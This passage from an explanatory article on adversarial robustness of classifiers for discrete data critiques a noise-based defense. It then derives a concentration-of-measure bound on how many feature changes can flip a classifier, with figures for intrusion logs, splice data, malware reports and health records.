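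Making attacks harder is a different goal from certifying robustness. An attack that needs ten times as many queries can still succeed, and an attacker who repeats a query can average out some of the randomness. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues test on synthetic data and assume an attacker with an *l*₂ limit. They also rate a feature's robustness by adding small random noise to it, which is meaningless for a categorical feature such as a merchant type or a diagnosis code. Their results therefore provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker who may replace a few categories.

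### A limit on any classifier

Some fragility may be unavoidable. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody study this using concentration of measure, the tendency of most points in a space with many independent dimensions to lie close to any region that isn't too small. Here, the region is the set of records the classifier gets wrong.

Let μ be the probability that a random record is in this region, and let *D* be the number of changes needed to move a record into it. Changing one feature changes *D* by at most 1. If the *n* features are independent, McDiarmid's inequality says that *D* is at least *t* below its average with a probability of at most *e*^(−2*t*²/*n*). Records in the region have *D* = 0, so they are below the average by the whole average. Setting *t* equal to the average gives μ ≤ *e*^(−2*t*²/*n*), which rearranges to

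average number of changes ≤ √(*n* ln(1/μ)/2)

Wang and colleagues' ordinary LSTM was 96% accurate on IPS, so μ = 0.04. With *n* = 20, a sequence would on average be at most 5.7 changes away from one that the classifier gets wrong. Better training can raise this limit only by lowering μ, and even an error rate of one in a million would raise it only to about 12.

| Data | Features | Limit for μ = 0.04 | Share of the features |
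|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 20 | 5.7 | 28% |
| Splice | 60 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Malware reports | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| EHR | 826,000 | 1,153 | 0.14% |

The limit grows with the square root of *n*, so in long records an attacker needs to change only a small share of the features. But attacks in experiments often need just one or two changes, far fewer than the limit. Concentration of measure therefore doesn't explain why current classifiers are so easy to fool, and it doesn't rule out an IPS classifier that resists three or four changes on most sequences.

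Real features aren't independent either, and the limit can fail when they depend on each other. In the extreme case, all 20 steps of a sequence always contain the same action. If the classifier is wrong only on sequences of one action, every other sequence is 20 changes away from an error. Intrusion logs and health records fall between this case and full independence, so the figures in the table are only a rough guide to them.
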